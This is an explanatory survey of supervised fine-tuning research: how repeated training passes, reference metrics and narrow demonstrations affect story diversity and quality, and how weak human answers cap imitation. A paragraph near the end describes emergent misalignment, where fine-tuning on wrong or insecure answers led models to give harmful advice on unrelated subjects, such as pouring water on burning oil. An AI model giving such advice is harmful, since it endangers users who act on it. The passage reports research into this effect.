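Repeated training on the same answers works against learning the spread of answers people would give. If the model is trained many times on one story about the dog and the grasshopper, it may give that story's opening a probability of 0.96. Its training loss on the opening is then only 0.04 nats, but it has become the narrow model, with an average loss of 3.692 nats on the openings that people in general would write. Sorensen and colleagues make only one pass through their data because, they argue, cross-entropy encourages a well-calibrated estimate of the spread only up to about one pass.

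But further passes over the training data can improve a model's answers while its held-out loss rises, as they did for InstructGPT. *LIMA* (2023) reports the same pattern. As training continued, the model's loss on 2,000 held-out examples rose while ChatGPT's ratings of its answers improved, so the final version was chosen by hand, using 50 examples. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), accuracy in mathematics and programming rose until about the fifth pass.

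The five openings suggest how both can happen at once. When the varied model becomes the narrow one, its loss rises from 1.715 to 3.692, but the share of good openings rises from 90% to 100%. A reader who sees one answer to each prompt would notice only the improvement. This may be only part of the explanation. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests another, the mismatch between the demonstrator's prefixes and the model's own.

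If extra passes make a model narrower, the harm should show up when people draw many answers to each prompt. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested this with 100 attempts at each programming problem. On one set, models solved 88.4% of problems at least once after one or two passes, and 87.2% after three. Results on another set were also worst after three passes, by less than a point. Both differences are small but in the expected direction. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a related drawback: models that made more passes scored better straight after SFT but had less potential to improve in later RL.

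### Comparing a story with the stored one

Evaluation with a single reference answer has the same weakness as training on one. The best-known automatic measures count overlapping words. BLEU, which came from machine translation, looks at how many of the output's words and sequences of up to four words also appear in the reference. ROUGE is a similar measure for summaries. Suppose the stored opening is "Biscuit the dog found a grasshopper in her bowl":

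| Opening | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuit the grasshopper found a dog in her bowl | 9 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Every morning Pepper woke her tiny green friend with a blade of grass | 2 of 13 | 0 of 12 |

The first opening swaps the animals, but the second is a good start. Another human writer would also do badly on this test unless they happened to think of Biscuit.

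Guan and colleagues compared such measures with their workers' ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories, half about 50 words long and half about 250. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was −0.02 for the short stories and −0.05 for the long ones. *UNION* (2020), which used stories from the same two collections, reports 0.03 and 0.12 for BLEU. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, did little better in Guan and colleagues' test, at 0.13 and 0.03. A paraphrase of the stored story would score well on BERTScore, but a good story with a different plot might not, because its meaning is different.

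References have some use in evaluating stories. For single stories, *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) found correlations of only about 0.3 between the best automatic measures and several human criteria. When it compared whole story-writing systems, the correlation between a version of ROUGE and ratings of relevance was 0.80. Chance matches and mismatches tend to cancel out over many stories. The survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) recommends reporting comparisons with a reference alongside other measures. It suggests that for longer stories, these comparisons are better suited to matching plots than to judging the whole text.

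Overlap becomes less informative as models improve. When Stiennon and colleagues' labellers chose between two summaries from SFT models, ROUGE scores matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from the RL-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Overlap is probably even less informative for stories about the same dog, which have much less in common than summaries of the same post.

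### A low loss and a bad story

The loss on human-written stories avoids one of these problems, because it counts every opening the model gave a high probability, not only the one it wrote. But it is still a poor guide to what the model will write. Theis and colleagues give the extreme example of an excellent model mixed with a source of pure noise, where the noise produces 99% of the outputs. The mixture gives any text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gave it, so the loss on a whole story rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. For a 300-token story, that is at most about 0.015 nats per token.

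Teacher forcing helps to hide the noise. Noise would almost never produce the opening words of a human story, so once the prefix contains a few of them, the mixture predicts as well as the excellent model. Its loss is higher only on those first few words. But when the mixture has to begin a story by itself, it nearly always begins with noise.

Training wouldn't normally produce such a model, since removing the noise would lower the loss. Theis and colleagues also mention a study of small image patches in which models with better likelihoods produced samples that fooled people more often. Still, their example of the noisy model shows that two models can have nearly the same loss and write vastly different text.

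*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which a model was fine-tuned on people's real comments and the stance each comment took. One pass reduced the loss on held-out comments from 4.35 to 2.51. Yet the versions that predicted stances best in validation got only 19.5% right in the final test, compared with 27.8% before training. Part of the decline came from outputs that named no usable stance.

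A language model's loss, which is lower for more predictable text, can also be used to judge a finished story. Guan and colleagues found that this worked better than BLEU, with correlations of about 0.3, but it favours repetition. When they repeated a phrase or sentence in a human-written story, an ordinary pretrained model tended to give the damaged version a lower loss than the original. Replacing some of a story's words with rarer synonyms, such as "joyful" for "happy", tended to raise the loss.

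## What fine-tuning does to variety in creative writing

Researchers measure variety by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the stories it writes. The result depends heavily on whether they compare wording, meaning or plot.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety count words. Self-BLEU, for example, uses BLEU to compare each of a model's stories with its other stories for the same prompt. A low score means little overlap and therefore more variety, but changing names and adjectives is enough to lower the score.

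To compare meanings, a program first turns each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. One measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of embeddings. Another, the Vendi Score, estimates how many different stories the set really contains:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the stories, divided by the number of stories. If 16 stories consist of eight copies each of two unrelated stories, V is 2. If 15 are copies of the same story and one is unrelated, V is only 1.26.

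*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) compares the plots of pairs of stories. A language model reduces each story to a diagram of characters, places and events, with labels such as "Character1" instead of names. It then estimates how many additions, deletions and relabellings would turn one diagram into the other, and divides by the number of parts in the larger diagram. For example, if it takes 12 changes to turn a diagram with 40 parts into one with 48, the distance is 0.25. Two stories with the same events but different names and phrasing should score close to 0.

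Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories from Reddit. Between the base version and the finished Think model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more similar even as their wording varied more.

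Variety is also easy to get if quality doesn't matter, since a program that prints random words will rarely repeat itself. Klypa and Cherednichenko tried λ-PR, a loss meant to balance variety and quality, on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its short stories were more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 3.7 compared with 22.5 after ordinary SFT, but a language model rated their quality at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.8.

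Readers seem to discount this kind of variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared several training methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The method with the greatest distance in meaning, 0.236, finished only 1.7% of its stories. People who read its stories in sets of five rated their variety at 2.95 out of 5. They gave 3.87 to DivLM, the method the paper proposes, which had a slightly smaller distance of 0.226 but nearly always finished its stories.

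### What each stage of training removes

Two projects measured variety after each stage of training in the Olmo family, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model write five continuations from each. These were the base model and the versions after SFT, preference training and RL with automatic checks. Karouzos and colleagues studied the smaller Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and code, with 16 answers per prompt.

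The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage. For the story continuations, variety means variation in style between continuations of the same opening. For the other two models, it means the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

| After | Olmo 32B, stories | Olmo 3 7B Think, all tasks | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
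| SFT | 83% | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 37–43% | 34% | 39% |
| RL | 37–43% | 38% | 34% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the loss of variety in the Think model, but in the story experiment preference training caused more of the loss than SFT did. The 17% lost at SFT in that experiment is also uncertain, because the base model continued the text while the later versions received an instruction in chat format. This change of format may explain part of the drop.

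The Instruct column is misleading unless one knows that the model's SFT began from the Think model after SFT, whose variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's. Further SFT on different data raised this to 62%. Training with the same loss can therefore either reduce or increase variety.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in variety between the Think and Instruct models to their demonstrations. Two related teacher models wrote the Think data, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Their explanation is plausible, but that range may be narrower than they suggest, because Ettinger and colleagues replaced many older GPT answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include visible reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues ruled out the possibility that writing out the reasoning restricts the final answer,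 since stopping the Think model from reasoning didn't restore its variety in general, although its stories became slightly more varied.

On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi Score of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models' answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Models trained by RL directly from the base model kept nearly all of its variety on these prompts, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. None of the rewards used in that RL training concerned creative writing.

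Some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure variety among the correct answers alone. Variety among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Stories can't be checked this way, so nobody knows how many of the base model's lost alternatives were worth keeping.

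### More varied than people

A base model is a questionable standard, because it can be more varied than human writers. When Li and colleagues measured how much style varied from one story to another, they found six times as much variation in the base model's continuations as in the *New Yorker* writers' own endings:

| | Variation in style between stories (people = 1) | Distance from people's range of styles |
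|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After SFT | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After preference training | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After RL | 0.52 | 0.52 |

SFT brought the amount of variation close to the human level, and preference training then cut it to about half. But SFT also moved the model's typical style further from the human one (last column).

Emotion followed a similar pattern. A classifier labelled about 20% of sentences in the human endings as showing conflict, compared with about 47% in the base model's endings and 7.5% in the finished model's. Pacing, by contrast, was too regular even in the base model. Human writers alternate between staying on one topic and jumping to another, and the base model's jumps were 8% less uneven than theirs. The gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after preference training, and RL didn't change it.

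The finished model also wrote in much the same style whatever it was continuing. The human endings of *New Yorker* stories differ sharply in style from those on StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, but the model's continuations of the two were almost indistinguishable on the same measure. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they noticed any of this. Their software for measuring style was trained mostly on web text, which may exaggerate distances to literary prose.

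### Why the spread shrinks

In theory, SFT should preserve the demonstrators' variety, because the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as they do. In practice it doesn't, which Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute partly to the neglect of rare answers in small datasets and partly to the model forgetting some of the range it acquired in pretraining.

They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset whose answers came from a single OpenAI model, and then had them write short stories. This table gives Self-BLEU for four of the models, with a language model's quality rating out of 5 in brackets:

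| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 (3.9) | 22.5 (4.8) | 12.7 (4.6) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 (3.7) | 24.5 (4.8) | 11.9 (4.6) |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 (2.9) | 23.8 (3.7) | 10.8 (3.6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 (2.9) | 22.3 (4.6) | 12.7 (4.5) |

Ordinary SFT improved quality but roughly doubled the overlap between stories in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen3, which had already been through other fine-tuning and kept producing step-by-step reasoning.

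TOFU, the loss that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, makes two changes. First, it computes the cross-entropy on a sharpened version of the model's probabilities. If the model gives the reference token 0.90 and one alternative 0.10, sharpening with a temperature of 0.7 turns these into 0.96 and 0.04. The upward push on the reference token is then 0.04 instead of 0.10, so training slows before the model becomes nearly certain.

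Second, TOFU multiplies each token's correction by a weight derived from focal loss:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p

With γ = 2, a reference token with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of about 1.2, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.03.

TOFU restored most of the variety but slightly reduced quality. This is weak evidence for the two proposed causes, because both changes discourage the model from becoming too certain, which would probably increase variety whatever had reduced it. Klypa and Cherednichenko also prove that, if training reached its optimum, the first change would have the same effect as ordinary SFT followed by sampling at a higher temperature, but they argue that real fine-tuning stops well short of that point.

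Skobelev and colleagues add chance as another cause of reduced variety. Suppose people choose equally between two openings, so two independent choices match half the time. A small training set will usually contain more of one opening than the other. If half of all training runs produce a model that uses the first opening 80% of the time, and the other half produce one that uses it 20% of the time, the models match the human split on average. But two answers from the same model share an opening with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Random errors in training therefore make models less varied, even if the errors favour neither opening overall.

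Their general formula for the expected ratio between the model's collision probability and people's is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2q·b)/C(q)

where b is the average error in the model's probabilities and q is the human distribution. The variance and ‖b‖² can only push the ratio up, but the last term can be negative and outweigh them. This happened when they trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language. With the least data, the models were too varied, because they had barely moved from their nearly even starting probabilities. Most of those trained on more data were too narrow.

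Klypa and Cherednichenko call lost diversity "an inherent characteristic of the standard SFT pipeline", while Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. These findings may not conflict, because the papers used different standards and different data. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared their models with the same models before SFT, while Skobelev and colleagues compared theirs with people. Skobelev and colleagues' models also learned from thousands of people's answers to the survey questions on which they were tested, whereas Alpaca mostly has one answer per instruction, all from the same source. A model that narrows after training on Alpaca may therefore be imitating that source quite accurately.

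### Teaching a model to write more varied stories

If narrow demonstrations are the problem, SFT on more varied ones should help. Sahu and colleagues produced such demonstrations by having two models write together. A base model chose the words wherever many continuations were plausible, and its instruction-tuned counterpart supplied the punctuation and more predictable words. They collected 12,000 answers to 4,000 general writing prompts, marked the base model's passages with special tags and fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on the result. The fine-tuned model inserts the tags itself when it writes alone. For comparison, they trained a model on the same text without tags, which is ordinary SFT.

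These are the results for stories by Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Distance in meaning | Distance in plot | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 |
| The two models together | 0.255 | 0.374 | 3.31 | 3.41 |
| SFT without tags | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 |
| SFT with tags | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

Ordinary SFT achieved about 90% of the gain in both kinds of distance, so imitation can make a model more varied, but the reason is less clear. In the second row, the two models' combined stories were closer to one another in meaning than the instruction-tuned model's own stories were, so the student's variety can't simply have come from them. Perhaps almost any new writing data would have loosened habits fixed by earlier training.

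Ordinary SFT was less successful on other models. On Qwen3 8B, it reduced the distance in meaning from 0.399 to 0.306 and lowered coherence from 3.50 to 2.38. The tags prevented most of this damage. Coherence and relevance still fell with tags on all five models tested, although Sahu and colleagues say their method doesn't sacrifice quality. A separate model, trained to predict people's preferences about writing, gave higher scores to four of the five, though.

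Human readers compared sets of five stories from the original Llama model with sets from the one trained with tags. They judged the tag-trained model's sets more creative in 70.3% of cases and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result isn't statistically significant. The readers agreed with each other about quality less often than expected by chance, so Sahu and colleagues left out the quality judgements.

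Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used imitation only as a first step. They continued pretraining a base Llama model on 18 million tokens of fiction, using the same loss as SFT but no prompts. To make the model follow instructions, they then added 60% of the difference between the weights of the instruction-tuned and base models. The distance in meaning between the resulting model's stories was 0.174, compared with 0.125 for the standard instruction-tuned model, but the share of complete stories fell from 73% to 11%. The fiction may not account for all of the extra variety, because adding more of the instruction tuning reduced that variety.

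They then applied RL to groups of ten stories written for the same prompt. Each story received up to 1 point for quality, based on whether it followed the prompt, was complete and contained no commentary about the task. A story that passed at least two of these checks could get up to 1 more point for differing from the rest of the group in genre, tone, style and names. SFT can't reward differences within a group, because it scores each demonstration separately. The distance rose to 0.226, and 98.5% of stories were complete. Human-written stories for the same prompts had a distance of 0.297, so the model went from 42% of the human figure to 76%. RL without the fiction stage reached only 0.167.

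### Good prose from one author's books

People also say that imitation produces dull prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and several models received the same task, to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The 28 writers and 516 other readers then chose between pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them.

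Fine-tuning led the expert judges, who were writers, to prefer the models' excerpts to human ones. When the models had only instructions and examples, the judges preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time, according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). After fine-tuning, the main study estimates that they chose the model's excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for likeness to the author's style. The other readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time, respectively. On quality, the fine-tuned model won more than half of its comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and training on more of an author's text made little difference.

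Part of the improvement came from removing clichés and other habits typical of chatbots. An automatic detector identified 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, expert readers wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives, while other readers mentioned flow and clarity.

The task favoured imitation, since it was to write in another author's voice, and the excerpts were too short to test a plot. The study also didn't measure variety, so a model that won most of its comparisons might still write nearly the same passage every time. The study does refute the idea that copying human text can only produce bland writing, and it used very narrow data, the books of one author at a time.

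### Narrow data or imitation itself

The evidence suggests that narrow data reduces variety more than imitation itself does. SFT brought models' survey answers close to the human level of variety, and it partly restored the variety of an Olmo model that earlier SFT had narrowed, so imitation does not always narrow a model. Preference training also accounts for some of the sameness that users notice in finished assistants.

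For stories, though, this is still an inference. About 3,000 examples were enough for surveys with a short list of possible answers, but nobody has shown how many are needed for plots. A direct test would fine-tune a model on many people's stories for each prompt and compare its variety with theirs before any preference training. WritingPrompts already contains several human stories for many of its prompts. If a model trained on enough of them wrote complete stories but still fell well short of the human distance of 0.297, that would be good evidence that imitation training itself limits variety.

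## How weak human answers limit the model

A model that learned from many people's stories might become as varied as its demonstrators, but it would learn to write both their weak stories and their good ones. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) write in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that fine-tuning on reference answers "inherently caps model performance at the quality level of the training data". A simple argument supports this claim, but the cap it establishes is lower than it may sound and applies only to a model that copies its demonstrators very closely.

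### The average as a ceiling

Suppose a model gives every answer exactly the same probability as the demonstrators do, and its answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the same judge scores the model and the demonstrators on the same prompts, the model's expected reward equals the demonstrators' average, because both are averages over the same answers in the same proportions. This is an objection to training by imitation only if the model could have given better answers.

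Real models are never exact copies. The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions over answers are:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the demonstrators' and the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. If every reward lies between 0 and R, then

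|expected reward of the model − expected reward of the demonstrators| ≤ R · TV(p, q)

To do better than the demonstrators, the model has to write some answers more often than they do and others less often. The total probability it moves is the total variation distance, TV(p, q). The model gains at most R per unit of probability, by moving it from the worst possible answer to the best. With R = 1 and a distance of 0.05, the model can score at most 5 points higher or lower than the demonstrators on a scale of 100.

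The next table gives an example with invented figures.

| Kind of answer | Reward | Demonstrators' probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Adequate | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 0.640 | 0.675 |

This model has moved 0.05 of its probability from poor answers to excellent ones, which raises its score by 3.5 points. The increase would be 5 points only if poor answers scored zero.

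A model that copied the demonstrators exactly would only match their average of 0.64. Like them, it would give an excellent answer to a fifth of requests and a poor answer to three in ten. This would be true even if one contractor had written all the excellent answers, because the prompt doesn't tell the model whose work to imitate. The better model in the last column has a cross-entropy loss 0.010 nats higher than the exact copy's, so training it to minimise that loss would pull its average back towards 0.64.

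For long answers the bound is much weaker. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects it to the loss:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(q‖p)/2)

To guarantee a distance of 0.05, the divergence over the whole answer must be at most 0.005 nats, which is about as unrealistic for a long text as the similar guarantee about variety. At a distance near 1, the bound allows any score. The demonstrators' average score is therefore the target of training, and a real model may score below it or, with cautious sampling for example, above it.

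### Why people write below their best

Lack of time is the most obvious reason human answers are weak. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks based on professionals' real work in 44 occupations and found that the average task took an expert seven hours. At that rate, answering InstructGPT's 13,000 training prompts would have taken 91,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person. Contractors who write thousands of demonstrations have to work much faster.

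Few contractors are experts in everything they write about. The same person may get a question about tax, a request for a poem and a bug in a program. On some hard tasks, people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can produce one. In *GDPval*, experts took a little over an hour to judge a comparison of answers, while doing the work took seven hours.

A competent writer can still write a poor answer if the instructions are unclear or unsuitable. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, had to guess what a user wanted. Often the people whose text ends up in a training set had no instructions at all, because they were writing for another purpose. For instance, a Reddit user who adds a one-line summary to a post expects readers to have the post in front of them.

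One such user asked for advice before a first date at the beach. His post said that he would be cycling there, and that he had once had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a proper date. He summarized this as a first date after three years in a relationship, which leaves out the cycling and gives a confusing account of his past. Stiennon and colleagues print his summary next to one by their RL model, which mentions the cycling and describes the date as his first ever.

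### What labellers thought of the Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 results are still the classic evidence that imitation can limit a model. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, and the Reddit users' own summaries got the top mark for overall quality 23% of the time. A supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate those summaries, got it 20% of the time, while an RL model of the same size got it 45% of the time. The RL model also scored higher than the supervised model on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary included.

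Labellers also chose directly between a model's summary and the Reddit user's. They preferred the largest supervised model's summary 43% of the time. They preferred the summary by an RL model with 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the supervised model's size, 61% of the time.

Longer summaries can include more, and the RL models wrote longer ones. To control for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the larger RL model's win rate against the Reddit users' summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

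A model that copied the Reddit users exactly would win half of its comparisons with them. The supervised model won only 43%, even though sampling at temperature zero helped it, so the quality of the human answers can't have been its only limit.

The RL results support the premise that the model could have written better summaries, although the RL model had also learned from about 65,000 human comparisons that the supervised model never saw. Stiennon and colleagues also sampled many summaries from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. They report that labellers found these about as good as the RL model's summaries when the average predicted reward was the same, so the supervised model could evidently write better summaries than it usually did.

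The Reddit users were at a disadvantage, because the labellers judged how well a summary informed someone who couldn't see the post. The team had also filtered the reference summaries by length. Its reward model later rated the discarded summaries as clearly worse on average, so imitating every Reddit summary would probably have produced a weaker model.

### When three copied sentences beat the reference

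The reference summaries for news articles did even worse. The standard dataset took them from the "highlights" that CNN and the Daily Mail published alongside their stories. As a comparison, Stiennon and colleagues used a trivial method, copying the first three sentences of the article:

| Summary | Average length in characters | Quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |
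| Supervised model, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, another supervised model | 316 | 5.92 |

The copied sentences were about 50% longer than the references. After an adjustment for length, their estimated score fell to 5.68, still slightly above the references' score. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, a program that copies three sentences can therefore do as well as a perfect imitation of the human summaries.

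The researchers suspected a mistake and checked the labellers' work. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitates references with added information learns to add details it has no source for, which is the problem Schulman described with demonstrators who know more than the model.

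T5's summaries scored higher than the references it was trained on, at almost the same length. This is consistent with the ceiling argument, because T5 produced them with beam search instead of sampling at the learned rates. T5 also copied a lot from the articles, which labellers evidently didn't mind. The 6.7B model, trained on the same references, scored slightly below them.

### Reference translations, and Llama 2's annotators

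Xu and colleagues looked for the same weakness in translation. They used FLORES-200, a well-regarded collection of human translations, and compared its references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA-13B, a model fine-tuned on human translations. Two automatic evaluators, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation without seeing the reference. These are averages over German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian:

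| | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA-13B | 88.33 | 92.68 | 85.62 | 93.07 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 87.30 | 94.21 |

Both models beat the references when translating into English. This result has been used to argue that copying references may not be the best way to train a translator. But FLORES consists of English sentences that professionals translated into other languages. For translation into English, the "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the models' input is the human translation.

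Xu and colleagues give an example of a reference translation they consider flawed. The English reference mentions a "CEP" in Haiti without explaining the abbreviation, while the Chinese version explains that it is the country's provisional electoral council. They treat the missing explanation as an omission from the reference, but more likely the Chinese translator added it.

In the other direction, where the references were actually translated by people, they had the highest average score from both evaluators. But ALMA's version scored higher than the reference for 35% or 42% of sentences, depending on the evaluator, and GPT-4's for 38% or 49%. Replacing the weaker references with these versions would raise the average quality, provided that the evaluators' scores were accurate.

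While training Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's team compared 180 of its annotators' answers with answers by the model trained on such data, and found that the model's were "often competitive". The team concluded that it could move annotation effort from writing demonstrations to comparing answers. Durrett reproduces the team's account in *Alignment, Instruction Tuning, RLHF*, a University of Texas lecture.

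This is roughly what the ceiling argument predicts, since a model that imitates people well should be competitive with them. Meta's own staff made the check informally and published no scores, but it suggests that more demonstrations of the same quality would have added little. Better ones might have helped, since Meta also found that data from different annotation companies led to markedly different models.

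### Experts and models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better against experts, but they haven't overtaken them in every kind of writing. *GDPval*, the broadest test, compared models with professionals who had 14 years' experience on average, using 220 tasks. Other experts in the same occupation judged the work without being told who had produced it, although quirks of style may sometimes have given the models away. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

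If that model had been trained to imitate the professionals on every task, almost half of the training answers would have been no better than its own. It could have learned from the rest. Experts most often preferred the human work because the models hadn't fully followed the instructions. The share of human answers that are no better than a model's has probably risen since, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time on these tasks. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, since two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time.

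Even a professional's work can contain mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same professionals' work to estimate the economic value of AI per unit of energy. It treats that work as a useful standard but does not assume it is "error-free". It adds that comparing a model's work with this standard measures relative quality. A model could match an expert on a task that both did badly.

In some fields people already prefer the model's answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), members of the public and therapists rated answers from language models and licensed therapists. Both groups rated the models' answers higher on every quality measured, and found them clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. Participants who could tell which answers came from a model still rated those answers higher. These ratings measure how an answer comes across to a reader, which may differ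 from how much it helps a patient. According to the study, people also remain wary of trusting AI with sensitive matters.

Doctors reached the opposite verdict in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026). Specialists compared an expert's summary of the research on a clinical question with summaries by three models. They ranked the expert's summary first 52% of the time, compared with an expected 25% if all four were equally good. Its lead on the detailed ratings was small and inconsistent, and Claude Sonnet's summaries were about as good. The other two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were already old by then, scored significantly lower on three criteria. One specialist correctly identified the expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

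For fiction, judgements of quality depend on the reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that expert judges had a low opinion of models given only instructions and examples, but general readers favoured these models for writing quality, choosing their excerpts between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. Developers who say that human demonstrations are too weak to imitate are relying on somebody's judgement of quality, and these two groups would give them different advice.

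Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that fine-tuning on well-known authors' books reduced experts' preference for the human-written excerpts on quality by 44.9 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for general readers. Imitating people can therefore still improve a model if they write well enough.

These comparisons don't directly show how far imitation alone can take a model, because the assistants in them had been through much more than SFT. They do show where more human answers could still help. Training a current model on another thousand answers by therapists might make its replies less appealing to readers, but a thousand careful summaries by headache specialists might improve the model.

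### How many wrong answers a model tolerates

Some demonstrations are simply wrong. If a model copied its training data exactly, a dataset with 25% wrong answers would produce a model that was wrong 25% of the time. Jian Ouyang, Arman T and Ge Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested this on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 examples about programming, finance, health or law, and varied the share of obviously wrong answers. A language model then judged each resulting model's answers to 100 new questions. The table gives the number of answers it rated as poor or dangerous:

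| Wrong answers in the training data | Programming | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When half of the demonstrations were wrong, only about a tenth of the model's answers were bad, probably because the experiment departed from the ceiling argument's assumptions in two ways. First, GPT-4o could already answer most of the questions, with 4 bad answers in programming and none elsewhere before fine-tuning, and one pass through 6,000 examples didn't make it an exact copy. Second, the tests used temperature zero, so the model tended to give whichever kind of answer it assigned the higher probability, instead of mixing right and wrong answers in the proportions it had seen. This would reduce bad answers while correct ones were more likely, and increase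 them once wrong ones became more likely.

Bad demonstrations also affected answers on other subjects. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful advice about unrelated things, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When 90% of the training answers about finance were wrong, the judge rated 22.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions as harmful if the training errors were obvious, and 38.9% if they were subtle. One model's answer recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. When half of the training answers were correct, the harmful answers disappeared. Training on bad programming answers never led to harmful answers on other subjects, which doesn't fit the earlier findings on insecure code.

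The paper is weak evidence for any rule about how much bad data is safe. Its abstract says that 10–25% wrong answers "dramatically degrade" performance, but its results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant, and the published figures support the results section. One table of finance results appears twice, a table of health results has a finance heading, and several tables report 0% alignment for models with no bad answers. A language model both wrote the test questions and judged the answers. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data to AI developers and so has an interest in the conclusion that careful data is essential. GPT-4o was also a finished assistant before the experiment, and far fewer errors might harm a model that had to learn a task from its demonstrations.

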